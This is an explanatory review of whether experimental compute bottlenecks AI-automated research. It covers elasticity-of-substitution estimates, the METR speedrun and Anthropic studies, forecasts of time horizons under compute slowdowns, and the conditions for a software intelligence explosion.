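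In the online discussion, the researchers concluded that compute could seriously limit an AI-driven acceleration of research, but said the study had not changed their views by a huge amount. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still wrote that experimental compute "could be a bottleneck" if it and model capabilities are strong complements.

The study also treats all researchers as interchangeable. Even if hiring more people could not make up for a lack of experiments, people or AI systems that think faster or choose experiments better might. Companies have had little opportunity to buy that kind of labour, so their past spending contains almost no information about it.

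Company records could help decide between the two versions. For each year, a company would need to report how much compute it used for experiments, how large those experiments were, and how often a result from a small run held up at full scale. These figures would replace the fixed third with data and show whether x had stayed constant.

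## Other evidence on whether research is limited by experimental compute

The two estimates from AI companies' records, 2.58 and −0.10, don't settle whether researchers can make up for running fewer experiments. Forecasters have also looked for evidence in manufacturing, thought experiments, company budgets and tests of AI agents on small research problems.

### Borrowing an elasticity from manufacturing

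In a blog post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI noted that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly ideas and experiments complement each other in AI research, so it used the σ of about 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval had found for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that, at this value, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

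Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, did not know how Epoch AI had reached the tenfold figure, so he reconstructed the argument with the CES formula. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights, unlimited research labour could then speed up software progress by at most about sixfold. This ceiling limits only the pace of progress, so the acceleration dies out only if new ideas also get harder to find.

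Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. The table gives the ceiling for values in and around that range, again with equal weights.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speedup from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 1.8× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

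Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe, and so prefers a range for ρ of −0.2 to 0. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from optimising every step, and it has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

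Davidson also doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply to automated research. Most measure how output responds over a short period, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that producers need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. In a factory that could take years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

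The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

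Finally, Davidson argues that AI could improve in several ways, such as through small experiments, better software around existing models, or training on data that models generate. Compute would stop an acceleration only if it limited all of them.

These are good reasons not to rely on 0.7, but they don't establish another value. The preferred range, −0.2 to 0, rests mainly on intuitions about a situation nobody has observed. It is also wide. When labour has grown a thousandfold, the formula already gives a 10-fold speedup at −0.2 and a 32-fold speedup at 0, although Davidson thinks the exact value matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. At a hundred-thousandfold, the speedups are 20-fold and 316-fold.

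### The abacus and the slow researchers

A critic of these calculations imagined an AI company with today's staff whose only computer was a person with an abacus. Someone there could use the same formula to argue that modern chips would make AI progress only about four times faster, which is absurd. The critic made the same point about a company with today's chips and one slow researcher.

Davidson replied that equal weights are reasonable only when neither input is extremely scarce. That seems true of AI companies today, since they pay very high salaries and their researchers still want more chips. In the abacus world, another researcher would be almost worthless, so the weights would be far from equal.

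The arithmetic supports this reply. If the weights are equal at today's mix and ρ is −0.4, cutting compute to a hundred-millionth of today's level would slow progress by a factor of about 18 million. Restoring the compute would speed progress up by the same factor rather than fourfold.

The critic's historical argument is harder to answer. By the critic's estimate, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. Suppose the output elasticities of compute and labour are equal now and ρ is −0.4. At the start of that period, when the ratio of compute to labour was 10,000 times smaller, compute's elasticity would have been about 0.98 and labour's 0.02, so extra researchers would have been nearly useless. Cost-minimising companies would also have cut compute's share of research spending from 98% to half since then,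 but companies seem to have moved towards compute instead. Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple CES model and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in that model.

The argument is weaker if the input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. That number has not grown by many orders of magnitude, so a low σ is consistent with past progress.

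To argue against this version, the critic imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and were at best as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company might progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the gains from better and faster staff to run out just above the level of today's researchers. A defender of the low σ could answer that the slow staff would not have time to use the chips they already had, so more compute would not help them. Davidson thought that unlikely, because they could still use more compute for automated searches or larger experiments, and called the example probably the strongest argument against this version.

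### Alternatives to the CES formula

A CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, but better algorithms can make the same chips and researchers more productive later. One proposed model of research on constant compute adds this feedback to an equation based on Jones's work on economic growth. It can be written as:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × (A^a × K)^κ × (A^b × L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, K is physical compute, L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents a and b measure how much better algorithms raise the productivity of compute and of AI researchers, while κ (kappa) and λ (lambda) are the output elasticities of the two inputs. With K and L fixed, the equation becomes:

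dA/dt = constant × A^(1 − β + aκ + bλ)

Progress accelerates if aκ + bλ is greater than β, even though the company never buys another chip.

This model doesn't settle how well the two inputs can replace each other, because multiplying them assumes that σ is 1. If a CES function with σ below 1 replaced the product, research effort would eventually grow only as fast as the input that improves more slowly. If better algorithms improved AI researchers without reducing the compute that useful experiments need, a would be zero and the ceiling on research effort would return. So the result again depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the leading models.

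Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that repeatedly doubling all research inputs cannot keep speeding up progress by the same proportion forever, though most growth models assume it can. A factory with twice the inputs can make twice as many of the same goods, but making the same discovery twice is mostly worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

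Experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but an individual experiment finishes sooner only if technology improves, for example through faster chips. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets more researchers or chips work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents. In the model, the scarcer of this technology and the research inputs limits effective research.

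If parallelisation technology improves as quickly as research inputs grow, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people because copies can share code, logs and context, but copies of one model also tend to share biases.

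Trammell's argument makes σ harder to measure. If a company adds researchers and progress barely changes, the company may lack either compute for their experiments or ways to divide the work. Adding compute as well would help distinguish these explanations.

### What research budgets reveal

AI companies spend most of their research and development compute on work other than the final training of released models. Such work used about 90% of this compute at OpenAI in 2024 and 77% to 88% at the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

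These percentages compare different uses of compute, so they don't show how much companies spend on compute relative to people. Whitfill and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 are $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the combined spending. If research compute instead cost 90% of the $5 billion total given by Epoch AI, compute's share would be 87% with the same salaries. Ho and Whitfill guess that the share is between 59% and 75%, and use 67%.

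If a company minimises its costs and returns to scale are constant, compute's share of the research budget equals its output elasticity, since otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by shifting spending between compute and staff. For example, if compute is two-thirds of the budget, 1% more compute raises research output by two-thirds of a percent. If the company has misjudged its needs, the shares still reflect what it believed about them.

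The same budget shares are consistent with any elasticity of substitution (σ). If compute makes up two-thirds of the budget, unlimited labour could speed up research by a factor of at most 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and 38 at σ = 0.9, with no limit at σ = 1. A budget dominated by compute is therefore not evidence that researchers cannot replace compute.

The share still affects Davidson's argument, which assumed equal weights. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.1 falls from 1,024 to 58. Someone who finds a ceiling below 30 implausible would then have to believe that ρ is above about −0.12.

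We could learn more about σ from changes in spending over time, but the public figures mix research with other costs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that staff at leading AI companies grew only two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. But compute spending can grow because a company has more customers to serve, even if its research budget has not changed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how companies allocate compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, though a series of snapshots would be more useful.

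Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate, because chips can now supply research labour as well as run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to divide them between labour and experiments.

### People and agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

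The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) compared the costs of human and AI research using the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. To estimate the human cost, it interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and improved training speed by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate how many hours every record took, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records with known times.

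Each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. As the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the cost of each 1% speedup stayed about the same, although further improvements normally get harder to find. The estimate is rough and leaves out most of the work behind ideas that contributors took from published research.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. The other four were better value than people, but only up to a budget of between $600 and $3,300, depending on the model. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and achieved a speedup of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The competition's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of these gains came from changes worth adopting.

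The newer agents kept improving past the horizon as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same gain, whereas human gains rose in proportion to spending. The horizon is sensitive to the estimate of how much people need to spend for a given speedup. For Opus 4.8, it would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for a 1% speedup, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

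Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches. If λ now stands for the share of apples within the robot's reach, the fraction left on the tree is:

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose an agent can reach 20% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. On a budget that lets a person pick 9.5% of the apples, the agent picks 12.6%. On twice that budget, the person picks 18.1% and the agent 17.3%. Doubling the agent's budget does not double the number of apples it picks, because it is running out of apples it can reach. A better model can reach more apples, so each new generation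 brings a burst of progress that then fades.

An agent in Andrej Karpathy's automated research project tried some 700 changes to a small language model's training code in about two days and found about 20 that together gave an 11% improvement. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work was not groundbreaking research.

Compute doesn't seem to have been the main limit for people or agents in the speedrun. One contributor spent about $3,000 on chips for 18 records, or about $170 each, while the time spent on a typical record was worth about $3,600. One of the two contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents had continuous access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would have cut that cost without greatly increasing the largest speedup the agents could find.

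That conclusion may not apply to leading models. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes on eight chips, while a new pretraining method may need millions of dollars of compute to test whether it works at full scale. The study shows that good ideas can be the main limit when experiments need little compute, but it provides little evidence about research that requires large experiments.

METR does not appear to have repeated the study with newer models. The six models it tested did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which led Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026.

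### Faster progress at Anthropic

More recently, METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

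Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The findings also do not show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. Ruling out training compute as the cause leaves experimental compute as a possible one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

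software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice the labour if compute doubles too. The formula assumes a σ of 1. Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this formula, but we cannot infer σ from the acceleration unless Anthropic discloses how much its research compute grew.

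### Direct tests

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve algorithms. Random assignment would prevent the best teams from also getting the most chips, which is a problem with using company records. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most do, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck.

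Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that varies both labour and compute between teams. This would be expensive, so they suggest replacing human labour with cheaper AI agents. Agents would also make it easier to test extreme mixes, such as a great deal of labour with very little compute. But agents can run out of ideas they are able to generate, and an experimenter could mistake that for a shortage of compute.

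The cheapest proposal, from Cunningham and colleagues, is to survey research managers about how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The test is to multiply the first two answers and compare the product with the third. If the CES formula holds, the product is smaller than the third answer when σ is below 1, equal to it when σ is 1, and larger when σ is above 1.

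| Change in each input | Product of the separate gains, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Gain from increasing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Multiplied by ten | 3.3 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

The table assumes equal weights and constant returns to scale. Managers are unlikely to guess accurately enough to tell 1.8 from 2.1, so questions about tenfold changes would be more informative, even though managers have less experience of them. The third answer also matters for Trammell's argument, because if managers expect much less than twice the progress from doubling everything, they may have trouble dividing up the work.

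Trammell suggests measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. The experiment would show how many agents can work together before they start duplicating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. To measure substitution between chips and agents as well, the experimenters would have to vary the number of each separately.

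Small problems take little compute to study, but they leave out the compute-intensive experiments that may matter most. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether a method works at the scale of leading models takes enough compute to train one, and few organisations have that much.

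## Forecasts when compute growth slows

Most forecasts of AI progress extend trends from years in which training compute grew about fivefold annually. Shortages of power, chips or money could slow this growth. How long this would delay AI progress depends on whether finding better algorithms requires ever more experimental compute. If it does, algorithmic progress slows too and the delay is much longer. Otherwise, algorithms can keep improving, and slower compute growth removes only part of the growth in effective compute.

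### Tying time horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long slower compute growth would delay AI progress. They measured capability by METR's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

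Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. The first equation makes the horizon depend on effective compute. The second resembles the earlier equation for research on constant compute, but its only input is experimental compute, and λ is now the elasticity of output with respect to experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave out researchers because they assume that compute is the main limit on research. This assumption rules out an acceleration driven by automated researchers alone.

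Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. While compute is growing quickly, the adjustment takes only months. Growth in the horizon is then:

growth of Y = θ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Here θ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the horizon's growth rate.

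This result depends on θ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was constant from 2019 to 2025, because horizons and compute both grew steadily. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods barely differ. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced size and data. The estimated θ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

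The check covers only two families, and most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores rather than measured on METR's own tasks. The gains also levelled off slightly for the largest models.

### The share credited to algorithms

θ also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by θ gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of physical compute leaves that of algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Their estimate includes post-training, unlike the older estimates from pretraining.

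In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares this rate with 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. Two other sets of estimates put this share at 40% and 52%.

The 46% is a share of past progress, made while compute for experiments was also growing fast. It can't be read as the share that would survive a slowdown, because algorithmic progress in the model depends entirely on experimental compute. Slower compute growth would therefore reduce the progress behind both the 46% and the remaining 54%.

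### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their main scenario on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate and that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

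| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-month horizon, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week horizon, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week horizon, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due in 2035 would arrive seven years late. Delays are also longer for milestones that require 80% reliability rather than 50%, because models reach a given horizon later at 80%. Under OpenAI's projections, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive four years late, which implies a much sharper slowdown than a halving.

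The last row of the table allows for the levelling off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve in which θ falls as compute grows, so each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. This lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven, although they call the evidence for a falling θ weak. If θ rose instead, their main forecast would overstate the delays.

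The forecast also assumes that growth in training and experimental compute will slow together. But a company could keep enlarging its final training runs for a while by cutting back on experiments, which use most of its research compute.

### Five years after compute growth halves

Suppose that training and experimental compute grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows almost 16-fold. If compute growth then halves, so that each doubling takes twice as long, compute's yearly growth factor falls from 4.5 to its square root, about 2.1. The table shows effective compute and the time horizon from the slowdown onward, with θ = 0.454.

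| Algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Effective compute after five years | Time horizon after five years | Years until the horizon is 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute or algorithms | 15.8× | 970,000× | 520× | 3.7 |
| Continues unchanged | 7.4× | 23,000× | 95× | 5.1 |
| Slows partly (σ = 1, staff keep growing) | 4.3× | 1,500× | 28× | 6.9 |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 4.0× | 980× | 23× | 7.4 |

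After five years, effective compute is 23 times higher if algorithmic progress continues unchanged than if it slows in proportion to compute growth, and the time horizon is about four times as long. The slowdown in compute growth delays a 100-fold increase in the time horizon by 1.4 years in the first case and 3.7 years in the second.

The third row assumes that research follows a Cobb-Douglas function with a two-thirds weight on compute, and that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Growth in the horizon then falls by 47%, compared with 50% when algorithms slow in proportion to compute. Whitfill and colleagues give 45% for a similar calculation, but they seem to have put the two-thirds weight on labour, whereas Ho and Whitfill had estimated two-thirds as compute's share of research spending. These figures are close because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute and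 so contribute little to the growth of research effort.

A σ below 1 does not necessarily lead to the bottom row, because staff has grown more slowly than compute at AI companies and so would be the bottleneck. If a unit of compute stays equally useful for research, slower compute growth could then have little effect on algorithmic progress until compute becomes the scarcer input.

The result also differs if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate. When training runs grow more slowly, so does the compute needed for each experiment, so a company whose training and research compute slow together can run as many of these experiments as before. Algorithmic progress slows proportionally only if it depends on the total amount of experimental compute and is not limited by labour, which is a more specific condition than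 complementarity.

The table also leaves out scale-dependent gains, which would shrink if training runs grew more slowly, even with research at full speed.

### The trend since the forecast

Time horizons have grown faster than the model predicted. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days since 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The original forecast's seven-month doubling time implies growth of a little over threefold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

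Measured compute growth has not accelerated to match. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so under the model a tenfold yearly rise in horizons would need roughly tenfold yearly growth in compute. If compute grew only fivefold a year and θ were 0.454, the same rise would need algorithmic efficiency to grow about 32-fold a year.

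However, the compute figures are poor evidence for the latest models. The fivefold rate is an average since 2020, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known. Compute for experiments may also have grown faster than compute for final training runs. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, and chips have improved about 1.5-fold a year in performance per dollar, which together suggest that its computing power has grown sixfold a year. That is still well below tenfold, and some of that computing power serves customers.

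Errors in measuring horizons probably don't explain the acceleration. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

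The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a problem for a model that assumes a given multiple of compute always has the same effect on the horizon. But it does not explain the recent acceleration, because leading AI models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025. If anything, it suggests that the older trend overstated progress while horizons were rising from 3 to 30 minutes.

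### What the faster trend reveals about substitution

The acceleration is evidence against a fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth. Something other than measured training compute must have contributed more than before, and candidates include reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better data and the AI assistance that METR studied at Anthropic.

This evidence does not show how fast horizons would grow if compute growth slowed. The acceleration happened while companies were still adding chips quickly, so researchers and AI agents did not have to make up for a shortage of experiments. The faster trend is consistent with an elasticity of substitution above 1, but also with one below 1 if experimental compute grew along with research labour. A company whose compute growth fell sharply while its rivals' did not would provide a better test, especially if it published its spending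 on experiments.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, took a position between the two extremes. It predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, a level the best public models have now reached on METR's newer tasks.

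### Whether compute growth will slow

The evidence for a slowdown is stronger for the late 2020s than for the next year. Epoch AI thinks the main trends will probably continue through 2030, and expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028. The leading companies can also increase their compute faster than the industry for a while, because Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to other users. But once they use most of the world's AI compute, theirs cannot keep growing much faster than the total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach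 their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Larger investments also take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimates that renting a few chips takes almost no time, while a very large data centre takes two to three years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Local opposition may add to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

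The timing of a compute slowdown matters because recent progress has brought some milestones forward. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in late 2027. If the growth rate halved immediately, the horizon would reach that length in mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than Whitfill and colleagues' projection of 2029, which assumed no slowdown, although METR's newer tasks are not strictly comparable with the older ones. If the recent trend holds, a compute slowdown starting in 2028 would be too late to delay a one-month horizon, but it could still delay much longer horizons by years.

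## Forecasts when AI automates research on fixed compute

If AI took over the work of AI researchers, every improvement in algorithms would add research labour, even if nobody bought another chip. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also estimate that, if AI reaches expert level without costing more to run, one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

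This extra labour might set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with physical compute and human staff held fixed. That depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how well research labour can replace experimental compute.

### The law of motion for algorithms

Most forecasters start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in the whole economy:

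dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, c is a constant and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ now allows for duplication. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, but at λ = 0.5 it brings only 1.4 times as much, because some researchers repeat each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

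growth of A = c × R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays constant and β is 0.5, this growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples.

When growth is steady, A grows λ/β times as fast as R, as it did with experimental compute in the slowdown forecast. Economists call λ/β the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A forecaster can estimate r from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort without knowing λ or β separately.

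The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. Even at λ = 0.5, a workforce a million times larger makes progress a thousand times faster. Trammell disputes the assumption that there is no such limit. In Trammell's model, r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the tools for dividing up research must also improve quickly enough.

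### When progress would accelerate

Suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. A fixed stock of chips can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. Once they greatly outnumber people, one percent better algorithms means one percent more research labour. This raises research effort by ε percent, where ε is the output elasticity of labour. Progress accelerates if the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

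λ × ε > β, or equivalently r × ε > 1

The elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, σ, determines how ε changes as AI labour becomes abundant. If σ is below 1, ε falls towards zero because researchers lack the compute to run enough experiments. If σ equals 1, ε stays equal to labour's weight in the Cobb-Douglas function. If σ is above 1, ε rises towards 1 because labour takes over the work that compute used to do.

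| σ | Research effort as AI labour grows | Condition for an explosion | Returns needed if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | β < 0 | No positive r is enough |
| 1 | Grows as A^(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute | (1 − γ) × λ > β | r > 3 |
| Above 1 | Eventually grows in proportion to A | λ > β | r > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu derive the same three conditions. A negative β would mean each discovery makes the next one easier, so a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible and conclude that an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 but not if it is below.

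These conditions describe the long run, but progress can still accelerate temporarily when σ is below 1. With equal weights, r = 3, λ = 1 and a σ of 0.83, the pace of progress would peak at 1.3 times its starting level, when efficiency had grown 32-fold, and then decline. A sudden arrival of AI labour could have a larger effect. Forethought calculates that, at this σ, unlimited researchers could speed up progress by up to about 30-fold. But research effort would jump only once, and progress would slow afterwards as ideas got harder to find.

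The conditions for an explosion change if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as in the earlier model of research on constant compute. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, research effort doubles whatever σ is, so an explosion needs only r > 1. If the number of useful experiments grows only with the square root of efficiency, r must exceed 2 when σ is below 1.

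The conditions in the table still apply if useful experiments must grow with the leading models. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on whether they must is mixed.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Most estimates of r come from fields where researchers have tracked algorithmic efficiency for years. Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied computer chess, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) relied on computer vision.

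| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Central estimate with compute fixed, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.28 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |

The last column shows why compute matters so much. The usual estimates of r measure returns when every research input grows, but on fixed compute only labour would grow. In a Cobb-Douglas function, Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on compute gives labour an output elasticity of one-third. Counting compute as a separate input therefore divides the relevant returns by three, which puts all the central estimates below 1. Even the top of the range for language models falls to 1.07.

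Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. In natural logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. With the same weights on compute and staff:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Faster algorithmic progress gives a higher r. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, Ho's more recent best guess, r would be about 2.0 and the returns with compute fixed would be about 0.67. At σ = 1, efficiency would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for the returns with compute fixed to pass 1.

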